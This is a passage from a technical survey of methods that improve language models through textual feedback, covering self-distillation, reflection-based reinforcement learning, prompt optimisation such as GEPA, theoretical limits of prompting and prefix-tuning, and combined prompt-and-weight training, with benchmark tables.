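| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both versions of GRPO in every row. The gains are large on puzzles and much smaller on mathematics, where the test questions differ more from the training questions. On Binary Matrix, ordinary training with revisions raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%, an exception to the claim that such training barely helps first answers.

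The critic was about thirty times as large as the model it was criticising, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge, which compiler feedback wouldn't provide. In another test, the experimenters replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, and kept self-distillation the same. The model did clearly worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This shows that the content of the critiques mattered, but not whether they helped by diagnosing the mistake well or by helping with the solution.

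### Training with written reflections

A model can also write its own critique. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, gets feedback from the environment and writes a reflection on how to improve. It then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains both attempts and the reflection, which receives the second attempt's reward. The method also trains the model to reproduce successful second attempts from the original task alone, so that it won't need the reflection later. Reflections that led to success are stored in a memory for use on other tasks.

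Two of the three test environments were FrozenLake and Sokoban, which are small grid puzzles. The model didn't get the rules and had to discover what the symbols and actions meant. The third was HotpotQA with a search tool. The table shows the final reward, including for a version without written reflections, in which the model saw the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better:

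| | GRPO | Full method | No written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban, Olmo3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

On Sokoban with Qwen, about two thirds of the gain over GRPO remained without reflections, so much of it came from the second attempt and the training on its successes. On FrozenLake with Qwen, the version without reflections did much worse than GRPO. Memory mattered less, since removing it made no difference to Qwen on Sokoban and raised Olmo's score from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that mistaken early reflections can stay in memory and mislead later attempts.

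*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains an agent that writes lessons into a memory. After each task, the agent estimates how much of it was completed and receives an extra reward if this estimate exceeds its best previous success rate on that task. With Qwen2.5-7B, RetroAgent beat GRPO by 18.3 points on simulated household tasks and 27.1 on Sokoban. Because it adds both the extra reward and the written lessons, these gains don't show how much the lessons contributed.

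Another approach is to train only the model that writes the feedback. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a coach with GRPO while the acting model stays frozen. The coach reads an attempt and writes advice, and its reward is 1 if the actor then succeeds. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 7.4% of the time alone, 23.4% with an untrained coach and 65.4% with a trained one. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, training the coach raised accuracy only from 81.9% to 82.9%. The FrozenLake puzzles have hidden rules that a coach can learn to infer from an attempt, while a mathematics problem already states everything the actor needs. Because the actor's weights don't change, it still has to read the advice each time.

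### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

A *feedback-conditional policy* puts the feedback before the answer, reversing the usual order. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions and GPT-5-nano comment on the answers, then trained Qwen to produce each answer from the question and the comment on that answer. Bad answers are still useful, because the model learns them as examples of what gets bad comments. After training, the user puts a favourable comment in the prompt along with the question.

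By Bayes' rule, the ideal version of this model would satisfy

P(answer | question, praise) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(praise | question, answer).

Suppose the original model is right 30% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, of the praised answers are right. A real model can't reach 79% accuracy just by reading praise in its prompt, since it still has to work out which answer would deserve the praise. Training on a fixed set of answers and comments raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%.

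Luo and colleagues then added a second stage. The model writes answers with praise in its prompt, GPT-5-nano comments on them, and the model trains on those comments. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. After the first stage, the model had clearly learned to use comments as instructions, since it scored 68.5% on MATH500 when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when it contained a harshly critical one.

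The paper's title slightly overstates its method. The final training loss contains no reward, but the experimenters prepared the data by choosing one correct and one incorrect answer per question for the first stage and using GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to select the favourable comments. The GRPO baseline also used GPT-5-nano's scores instead of an answer checker, so the method tied with a weaker form of GRPO than developers would normally use for mathematics.

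The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that feedback-conditioned training may teach a model to follow critiques even when they are wrong. Praise can also have side effects. When favourable comments mentioned conciseness, the model's answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues had to filter out comments about length.

### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

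Shorter answers can accompany either higher or lower accuracy. In the science and tool-use experiments, models trained with SDPO wrote answers about a third as long as those from GRPO and were usually more accurate. One GRPO answer to a chemistry question contained "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times. On mathematics, however, Kim and colleagues found that SDPO shortened the reasoning and made the model worse. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with a correct solution as the self-teacher's extra context. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems not in the training data, fell by about 40%, whereas training with GRPO instead raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

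Their explanation is that a model reasons differently when it has seen the solution than when it has to find it. On 100 hard problems, the untrained model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" 182.5 times per answer. With the full solution in its prompt, it used them 8.8 times, and its answers shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Self-distillation trains the student to copy this confident style even though it must answer without the solution, so it loses the habit of questioning a step and going back.

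A simpler experiment supports this. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers written either with or without a solution in view:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without a solution in view | 51.04 | 40.00 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with a solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 65.52 |

Every training answer was correct, yet the last model lost more than half of its score on both AIME tests. The two sets of answers also differed in length, at about 12,000 and 2,000 tokens, so expressions of doubt may not be the only factor. To test their role, the experimenters penalised ten words that express doubt during GRPO, even in correct answers. Scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This suggests that losing these expressions causes part of the damage, but the penalty also discourages ordinary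 uses of words like "check" and "likely".

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports a similar effect in two other models. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning without expressions of doubt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AIME24 score from 13.3% to 6.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 16.7% to 3.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so these drops are two and four problems.

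Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO worked for chemistry and programming because the training questions varied little. The chemistry dataset has six main types of question, and LiveCodeBench has 131 problems that the model practises repeatedly. On 128 or fewer mathematics problems, SDPO also trained Qwen3-8B quickly and shortened its answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, SDPO's training score fell behind GRPO's. On unseen problems, the SDPO-trained model did worse the fewer problems it had trained on, and even training on the full dataset left it below the untrained model.

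This makes the LiveCodeBench result harder to interpret. The model was trained and tested on the same small set of questions, which is where SDPO's confident style helps most and its drawbacks are hardest to see. The held-out science questions are better evidence, but most of them probably resemble the training questions closely.

In the mathematics experiments, the self-teacher was given complete solutions, so the results don't show that error messages or critiques cause the same harm. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution and left only the final write-up, the damage was smaller. A critique that points to one bad step might do less damage still, because nothing in it would lead the self-teacher to change the rest of the answer.

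*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation from a reference solution and from a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step. Training with the critique scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution. The critique's advantages were concentrated on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, and it left the correct parts unchanged. The reference solution also beat GRPO, by about 11 points, so showing the self-teacher a solution doesn't always do harm.

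A critique is useful only if the critic accepts the task as the developer defined it. One task in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) required the student model to use a base-9 convention for its answers. GPT-5 mini, the critic, struggled to accept the convention, and its reasoning became so long that the experimenters abandoned the full runs as too expensive. Preliminary runs had improved accuracy only slightly. For that task, the experimenters switched to feedback that the student wrote itself.

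## Why would a frozen model have a ceiling, and what can context add?

Self-distillation changes a model's weights so that it no longer needs the feedback. A prompt optimiser leaves the weights unchanged, so any improvement has to come from what they can already do with better text. How much better text can help depends on why the model was failing.

### Defining the ceiling

Let S(c) be the average score a frozen model gets on new questions from a task when it reads the text c along with each question, and let c₀ be the starting prompt. Then

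context ceiling = max over c of S(c)

headroom = context ceiling − S(c₀).

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* defines the two quantities this way, with the weights, scoring rules and sampling settings all fixed. The settings can affect headroom even when the model and prompts stay the same. For example, DeepSeek left many MATH-500 answers unfinished, so a higher token limit might have raised its starting score and left less headroom.

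Headroom also depends on the starting prompt. GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, starting from a one-line prompt. A developer who started from GEPA's final prompt would have the same ceiling but 20 points less headroom. When Giummarra and colleagues ran a pilot with a hand-tuned starting prompt, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt found an improvement.

Nobody can measure the ceiling directly, because there are too many possible prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens each, and GEPA generated fewer than a hundred prompts for each of its six tasks. The best prompt found therefore gives only a lower bound, such as GEPA's 62.33 for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, subject to the test's sampling error. The bound has to come from questions not used in the search, because a score on the selection set can exceed the true ceiling by chance.

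A search may find no improvement even when a better prompt exists. Gao and colleagues' trained prompt writer beat GEPA on reasoning benchmarks, so GEPA's scores there were below the ceiling. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every model and task unless P = NP. But their proof uses a transformer built to encode a logic puzzle, so it doesn't establish how hard the search is for an ordinary model on an ordinary task.

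### When the prompt doesn't call on a skill

A frozen model may fail because the prompt doesn't trigger a skill the model has, because the model lacks a fact that text could supply, or because it lacks a skill that text can't give it. All three can produce the same wrong answer. The way to tell them apart is to see what kind of text, if any, corrects the answer.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, report an extreme example of an unused skill. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, single words or numbers in an input-output format with no instructions. The tasks included giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, translating into French and doubling a number. The model averaged 0.3%, usually because it copied the input. With 16 solved examples in its context, it averaged 89.3%. Sixteen word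 pairs can't teach a model French, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

Going from 8 to 16 examples gained 4.1 points, but going from 16 to 32 gained only 0.4. When the task was to double a number, the model scored 80.6% with examples in its context and about 99% after LoRA training on the same examples. That gap doesn't establish a ceiling, since an explicit instruction to double the number might have worked better than the examples.

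Sometimes a model stores facts that it can retrieve only when given a particular kind of cue. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. If the subjects were landmarks, the attributes might be the country and the year of construction. The filler words between a subject and an attribute indicated which attribute was coming, and the model learned the facts well. But its accuracy was close to zero when the experimenters removed the filler and gave it example pairs instead, like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the answer should be Greece.

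Fine-tuning the model on pairs about half of the subjects made it succeed on the other half too. This training contained no facts about the other half, so the model must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already had. Prompts with the original filler words could already retrieve those facts before fine-tuning. A prompt search limited to example pairs would have estimated the model's ceiling as near zero, while a search that could also write filler would have estimated it as much higher.

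### When the model lacks a fact

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on a task where the model was short of information. GPT-4o had to write kernels (small low-level programs) for an AMD neural processing unit (NPU), a new chip with little public code. The score was vector utilisation, which measures how much a kernel uses the chip's hardware for processing many numbers at once.

GPT-4o's kernels averaged 4.25% utilisation, even though it could revise each one up to ten times after reading feedback from the environment. A compiler error can show that an instruction doesn't exist, but it may not include the correct one. With GEPA, errors triggered a search of the technical manuals, the relevant passages were added to the feedback, and average utilisation rose to 30.52%.

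The manuals account for only part of this gain. The same revising agent reached 16.33% when it could consult them but didn't use GEPA. It reached 26.85% with a single prompt written by GEPA and no access to the manuals while it worked, so the prompt must have carried much of the useful information. GEPA was tested on the same kernels it was optimising for, so 30.52% measures how well it searched for solutions to known problems and doesn't predict how GPT-4o would do on new kernels.

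### Knowledge from the reflection model

A reflection model may also supply information that the frozen model lacks. If the reflection model was trained on the NPU manuals, it can write the relevant instructions into the prompt without looking them up.

A better reflection model doesn't raise the context ceiling, because the maximum already covers every possible text, whoever writes it. It only helps the search get closer. But a developer wants to know the best score the whole system can reach, including the reflection model, the feedback function and any documents they can use. Changing one of these can move this practical limit even though the frozen model stays the same.

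The limit can move much further if the system writes new text for every question. A strong model could then put the answer in the context, and a weak model could score nearly 100% by copying it. Anyone who claims there is a ceiling therefore needs to specify who writes the text and whether they see the question first.

Skianis and Likas measured how much a stronger model's own knowledge can contribute, although their strong models edited a weak model's weights instead of its prompt. The editors received 16 examples and often added more from their own knowledge. When they were restricted to the 16, the edited model's accuracy fell by 11.6 points with GPT-6 Astra as the editor and by 5.4 with Gemini 4 Argon. In another test, Gemini received a description of each task and 16 inputs without answers. The edited models averaged 94% in the 14 of 18 runs that Gemini finished, or 83% across all 18.

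The stronger model may contribute less when it writes prompts. In the TextualRL experiments, Qwen3.8-27B did almost as well with instructions it wrote itself as with GPT-5.5's. A weak model could also fail to use guidance from a stronger one.

### What a prefix can't change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) argues that context can bring out or combine a model's existing skills but can't give it a completely new one. The argument starts from *attention*, the step in which a transformer computes a weighted average over the tokens it has read. These weights add up to 1 and are separate from the model's parameters.

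Petrov and colleagues analyse *prefix-tuning*, which adds trained vectors before the input at every layer. A *soft prompt* adds such vectors only at the first layer, and they don't have to correspond to any word. A soft prompt can do anything a text prompt can, and prefix-tuning can do anything a soft prompt can. A limit on prefix-tuning therefore also applies to text prompts.

Suppose an attention step gives three tokens of the question weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In general,

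new weight on a token = old weight × (1 − weight taken by the prefix).

If one token gets twice as much attention as the next, it still does so whatever the prefix contains. The prefix also adds its own vector to the average, which pushes the result in a fixed direction if the prefix is a single vector. Fine-tuning can also change the ratios of attention between tokens.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix-tuning reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that order.

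Prefix-tuning worked well when the model already had the skill. Another model learned to sort digits in ascending and descending order and to add one or two to every digit, but with no indication of which task to do. A prefix for any one of these four tasks gave at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix could also combine sorting with adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on counting how many times each digit occurred, even though a two-layer transformer with the right weights can do this.

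The calculation about ratios applies within a single layer. The next layer receives different inputs, so its attention over the question can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention considerably in language models, especially when they are long, and argues that prefix-tuning must perform badly for some other reason. The counting experiment is still evidence of a limit in a deep network, whatever the mechanism. But the model in that experiment could do four simple tasks. A model trained on a large part of the internet has many more skills to combine, so we can't tell from the experiment which practical tasks would need a new skill.

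*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a stricter result for one specially built transformer. No prompt of any length, including soft prompts, can make it reproduce both of two training examples, but changing some of its weights can.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. A model that has trained on many tasks has to work out which one it is facing, and an ideal model would do this by Bayes' rule:

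P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task).

Here P(task) is how common the task was in training. A prompt is evidence that makes some tasks more likely and others less likely. If P(task) is zero, the task's probability remains zero given any prompt.

Their example is a network trained to predict coin flips, where each coin has a different bias. If every bias is equally common, the ideal prediction after h heads in n flips is a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads. To make the network predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, we can give it a prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips, for which the ideal prediction is exactly 20/100. One more head would raise the prediction only to 0.208, so the prompt effectively sets the network to predict that coin.

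The method fails when the coin could be either of two, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the second one, so the right prediction is 0.80. Without a prompt, the network predicts 0.92. With a prompt of 49 heads and 49 tails, it predicts 0.55, because the prompt is strong evidence that the coin is roughly fair. With a short balanced prompt, the prediction can be close to 0.80 after ten heads, but it is too high after twenty. The network would have to assign high probability to two biases and low probability to everything between them, and no sequence of flips can make it do that.

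Genewein and colleagues confirmed this with small networks. Prompts worked for the single coin. For the two-coin mixture, even soft prompts couldn't make the predictions optimal, but changing the weights could.

Unlike the coin network, a language model can be told in its prompt that the coin is one of two. If it learned from its training text how to use such statements, the mixture is a task it already knows. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell what counts as a substantially new task for a frontier model. A coin with a bias that didn't occur in training wouldn't count, since the network can already handle similar ones.

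### How prompting can also be universal

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is *Turing-complete*. They construct one transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

Their transformer is an interpreter for a small programming language. The prompt contains a program of simple instructions, such as writing a 0 or 1, moving along a tape, or jumping to another instruction if the current symbol is 1. The transformer runs the program one step at a time and records each step in its output, so it can later reconstruct the computation's state. A calculation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer needs at most on the order of t log t steps here.

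Qiu and colleagues chose the weights so that the model executes instructions perfectly, and they assumed exact arithmetic and as much output as the model needs. A trained language model has none of these guarantees. If it followed each instruction correctly 99.9% of the time, it would complete a 1,000-step program without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the network doesn't even need training. A single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. The prompt makes the layer act like a *kernel estimator*, which predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points. The prompt vectors contain the information about the function, and ordinary words can't produce arbitrary vectors. The survey *On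 the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a similar result for prefix-tuning.

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| | What the context can contain | Where the weights come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Ordinary tokens | Built to run programs | Any computable function |
| Hsu and Lai | Any vectors | Random | Close approximation of many continuous functions |
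| Petrov and colleagues | Any vectors, at every layer | Trained on a few simple tasks | Known skills and some combinations |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tokens or vectors | Trained on coin flips | A single coin, but not a mixture of two |
| Yu and colleagues | Ordinary tokens, of limited length | Any fixed weights | Some tasks remain out of reach |

Qiu and colleagues prove that there exists a transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Training may not have made a developer's particular model able to carry out such prompts reliably.

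The length of a prompt also limits how many different behaviours it can specify. With a vocabulary of ten symbols, there are only ten one-symbol prompts, but there are 10^10 ways to assign a one-symbol answer to each one-symbol question. Some prompts would need at least ten symbols for each assignment to have its own. This limit matters most for arbitrary tables, where the prompt has to specify every entry. A rule such as "add one" needs few words if the model can already apply it.

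Yu and colleagues add that a prompt can be too short or too long. A prompt that is very short compared with the answer has little influence on the later parts of the answer. An extremely long one outweighs the question, so the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length. They assume *softmax* attention, as in real models, where the weight on each token shrinks as the text grows. Qiu and colleagues use *hardmax* attention, which can pick out one token however long the text is.

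Their theorems don't establish the length at which a real model would start to have difficulty, and worst-case guarantees can be very loose. Yu and colleagues also give a bound on how far a prompt's success rate on sample questions can differ from its rate on new ones. With a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 150,000, it would take nearly a million sample questions to guarantee a difference of at most 10 points with 95% confidence. GEPA's selection set for HotpotQA had 300 questions, and its gain still carried over to the test questions.

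### When a model doesn't use good feedback

Even if the context contains the information a model needs, the model may not use it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this by giving models nearly ideal feedback on their own answers:

1. A solver model answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads it along with the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It then explains which step was wrong and how to fix it. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the explanation.
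3. The solver tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context. This continues until it succeeds, or for up to ten rounds.

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) as solvers on nine tasks. They compared each solver's final accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Progress then slowed, and even the best models ended 15–25% below their targets on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below on GPQA.

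The explanations did raise Llama 4 Maverick's score on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Its score on GPQA rose by 10.6 points to 96.5%. But GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right within four attempts. On the multiple-choice tests, the models often kept returning to one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

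Jiang and colleagues then used o4-mini to classify why the two Claude models never solved some questions. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and model, to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

They call this failure *feedback resistance*, but the name covers two different problems. A model that picks the same rejected option again isn't using information it has. A model that is told which step of a calculation was wrong may understand the correction and still be unable to carry it out. The experiment included multiplication with invented rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, where no model got above 20% after ten rounds. A missing skill probably explains part of that failure, but the feedback was also less reliable on this task.

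Jiang and colleagues helped with the first problem by forcing the solver to try something new. They sampled 25 answers at a time, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest. Accuracy improved but stayed below the target on every dataset. They found no clear link between resistance and the solver's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

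These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current models. The experiment also tested repeated corrections of a single answer, while a prompt optimiser writes general advice for many questions. But the same limit applies to an optimised prompt, which can only help if the frozen model acts on it.

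## How far does prompt optimisation get compared with training the weights?

An experimenter can measure the effect of keeping the weights frozen by optimising a model's prompt, separately training the same model's weights on the same task, and comparing the results. When Agrawal and colleagues did this, prompt optimisation with GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by 6 points on average, but it was unclear whether GRPO had trained for long enough. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which Agrawal also co-wrote, gave reinforcement learning a much longer run, and it finished well ahead of GEPA. Using both gave the best results.

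### The training cycle

The combined method, Fast-Slow Training, repeats three steps:

1. The trainer fetches the next six batches of training problems.
2. GEPA searches for better prompts on those problems, starting from the prompts of the previous cycle. The model does the rollouts with its current weights, and GPT-5.2 is the reflection model. GEPA returns four or eight prompts from its Pareto frontier instead of only the best one.
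3. The trainer keeps these prompts fixed and updates the weights six times. The model attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided evenly among the prompts, and the trainer compares all eight scores with one another, as in GRPO.

The textual feedback affects only the prompts, while the weights are trained on scores. A rollout can have a positive advantage because its prompt was better or because the model happened to do better with the same prompt.

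The benefit of adding GEPA to reinforcement learning depends heavily on how GEPA is set up. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a Python function without running it, reinforcement learning alone reached 39.7% after 500 steps. Adding GEPA with its original settings, which produced a single prompt and allowed complete rewrites, gave 39.9%. Producing eight prompts and limiting GEPA to small edits gave 42.8%. Running GEPA less often also reduced the benefit, probably because the prompts no longer suited the changing model.

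### Where each method levelled off

Besides CodeIO, the experiments used Polaris, a set of mathematics problems, and HoVer-hard, a version of HoVer in which the model writes a single follow-up search query. The model was Qwen3-8B, except on mathematics. These are the accuracies on held-out problems for two of the tasks:

| | Before optimisation | GEPA alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Fast-Slow Training |
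|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

GEPA alone achieved 40% of reinforcement learning's gain on CodeIO and 44% on HoVer-hard. Interleaving the two added another 2 to 3 points.

In the earlier comparison, GEPA beat GRPO on HoVer by almost 14 points. The tasks differ, since the earlier system made several searches and HoVer-hard requires one query. Reinforcement learning also used a newer algorithm here, CISPO, and had used about 280,000 rollouts on CodeIO by the point shown in the table, whereas Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000. The two results are consistent if prompt optimisation is ahead when rollouts are scarce and reinforcement learning overtakes it later.

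A longer GEPA search didn't improve the final score on HoVer-hard. To check whether GEPA had stopped too soon, the experimenters gave it as many evaluations as Fast-Slow Training uses on prompts in 300 steps, then trained the weights with the resulting prompt. The model scored 18.5%, compared with 18.7% when it used the prompt from an ordinary GEPA run. The weight training could have hidden a small improvement in the prompt.

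### Reading the fitted asymptotes

A training run may stop while the model is still improving. *Learning, Fast and Slow* therefore also estimates where each run was heading, by fitting an S-shaped curve to its accuracy:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of training, R₀ is the starting accuracy, C_mid is the amount of training that produces half the gain, and B sets how sharply the curve bends. A is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never reaches.

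| | Fast-Slow Training | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 47.4 | 43.0 |
| Math (Polaris) | 49.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer-hard | 25.0 | 17.3 |

The HoVer-hard results are a reason for caution about the fitted asymptotes. Reinforcement learning's best measured score was 19.7%, above the 17.3% that the fit gave as its upper limit. Fast-Slow Training's best score was 22.9%, below its asymptote of 25.0%. The gap between the two methods is therefore 7.7 points in the fit but 3.2 in the best measured scores. A best score includes some luck, but that is true of both runs. On CodeIO the fitted gap is 4.4 points and the measured gap is 2.3.

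Fits like this can go wrong because very different asymptotes can produce nearly the same curve over the measured range. Suppose accuracy starts at 0, and one curve has A = 25, B = 1 and C_mid = 100 steps, while another has A = 30, B = 0.77 and C_mid = 155. Between steps 50 and 300, they never differ by more than about 0.5 points, or roughly one problem on HoVer-hard's test set of 221. Ordinary noise could make either curve fit better, even though their asymptotes are 5 points apart.

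On HoVer-hard, the fitted asymptotes for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, were 22.3% with Fast-Slow Training and 19.9% with reinforcement learning, a gap of 2.4 points. The Fast-Slow Training fit was constrained not to fall below the best measured score, but the reinforcement learning fit fell below the 21.0% that reinforcement learning had already reached. The measured gap was 1.3 points. Fast-Slow Training scores higher either way, but the measured gaps are a more reliable guide to how much it helps.

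### Separating the prompt from the weights

Fast-Slow Training produces both new weights and new prompts, so an experimenter can swap each of them for the original and see what remains. On HoVer-hard, *Learning, Fast and Slow* gives the following scores, all from eight attempts at each test problem:

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | From Fast-Slow Training | 10.6 |
| From Fast-Slow Training | Original | 11.6 |
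| From Fast-Slow Training | Optimised for the untrained model | 17.9 |
| From Fast-Slow Training | From Fast-Slow Training | 21.2 |
| From reinforcement learning | Original | 16.4 |
| From reinforcement learning | Optimised after training | 19.3 |

Optimising the prompt and training the weights contribute about equally. If the untrained model scores around 2.6%, optimising the prompt alone adds 8 points and training the weights alone adds 9. Adding both gains to the untrained score would give 19.6%, slightly less than the 21.2% reached when the two are combined.

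The prompt developed alongside the weights, so a separate prompt search might not achieve half the gain. In this case the difference is small, since GEPA alone reached 10.1% on the untrained model. The 11.6% in the second row is more misleading, because weights can do much more on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 16.4% with the original prompt. When a good prompt is present throughout training, the weights apparently don't need to learn everything it provides.

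The dependence on the prompt is clearer on CodeIO, where the weights from Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1% with their own prompt but only 25.1% without it. Reinforcement learning without an optimised prompt scored 38.1%, so a developer who uses Fast-Slow Training has to keep the prompt to get the higher score.

On mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from training the weights. These runs used a version of Qwen3-8B made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on mathematics, because the standard version already did too well on such problems. The fine-tuned version was worse at following instructions, so the result may reflect a model that couldn't use its prompts well, and isn't good evidence that prompts are useless for mathematics.

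*Learning, Fast and Slow* also tried training the weights to imitate the model with its optimised prompt, a form of self-distillation without any reward. On HoVer-hard, this scored higher than the optimised prompt alone but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

### Finding a first success

When a model never succeeds, GRPO and similar methods have nothing to learn from. *Learning, Fast and Slow* created this situation with a star-shaped graph. Twenty-five chains of about 20 nodes lead away from a starting node, and only one ends at the destination. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and has to write out the correct path. Any wrong node gives a reward of 0. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 50 test problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

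With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise at about step 50. The feedback showed where a path had gone wrong, and GEPA turned this into advice that helped the model solve a few problems. Those successes gave reinforcement learning some rewards to learn from, and the reward then rose quickly.

Fast-Slow Training's advantage over reinforcement learning is smaller in rollouts than in steps. Reinforcement learning used about 64,000 rollouts over 250 steps. Fast-Slow Training took 50 steps and used 12,800 rollouts for its weight updates and up to about 8,600 more for GEPA, roughly a third as many in total.

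This puzzle is also unusually well suited to prompting. Working backwards from the destination leaves only one connection to follow at each step, so one sentence of advice can remove the difficult choice. GPT-5.2 might have produced that advice without any feedback, and the comparison doesn't separate the model's prior knowledge from the effect of the feedback.

### Where prompts keep up with reinforcement learning

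Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, tested a similar combination, E-SPL, on much larger models. In each training step, three prompts compete on the same problems. A frozen copy of the model studies the successes and failures of the winner and edits it, while reinforcement learning updates the weights from the same rollouts. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the results on competition mathematics were:

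| | Before optimisation | Prompts alone | GRPO alone | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |

Prompt optimisation and GRPO did about equally well here, and the one-point difference on AIME is a third of a problem. E-SPL, which combines the two, had its largest advantage on BeyondAIME, where the model trained on easier problems than those in the test. With as many rollouts as E-SPL, GRPO reached 39.2%, while three runs of E-SPL averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4.

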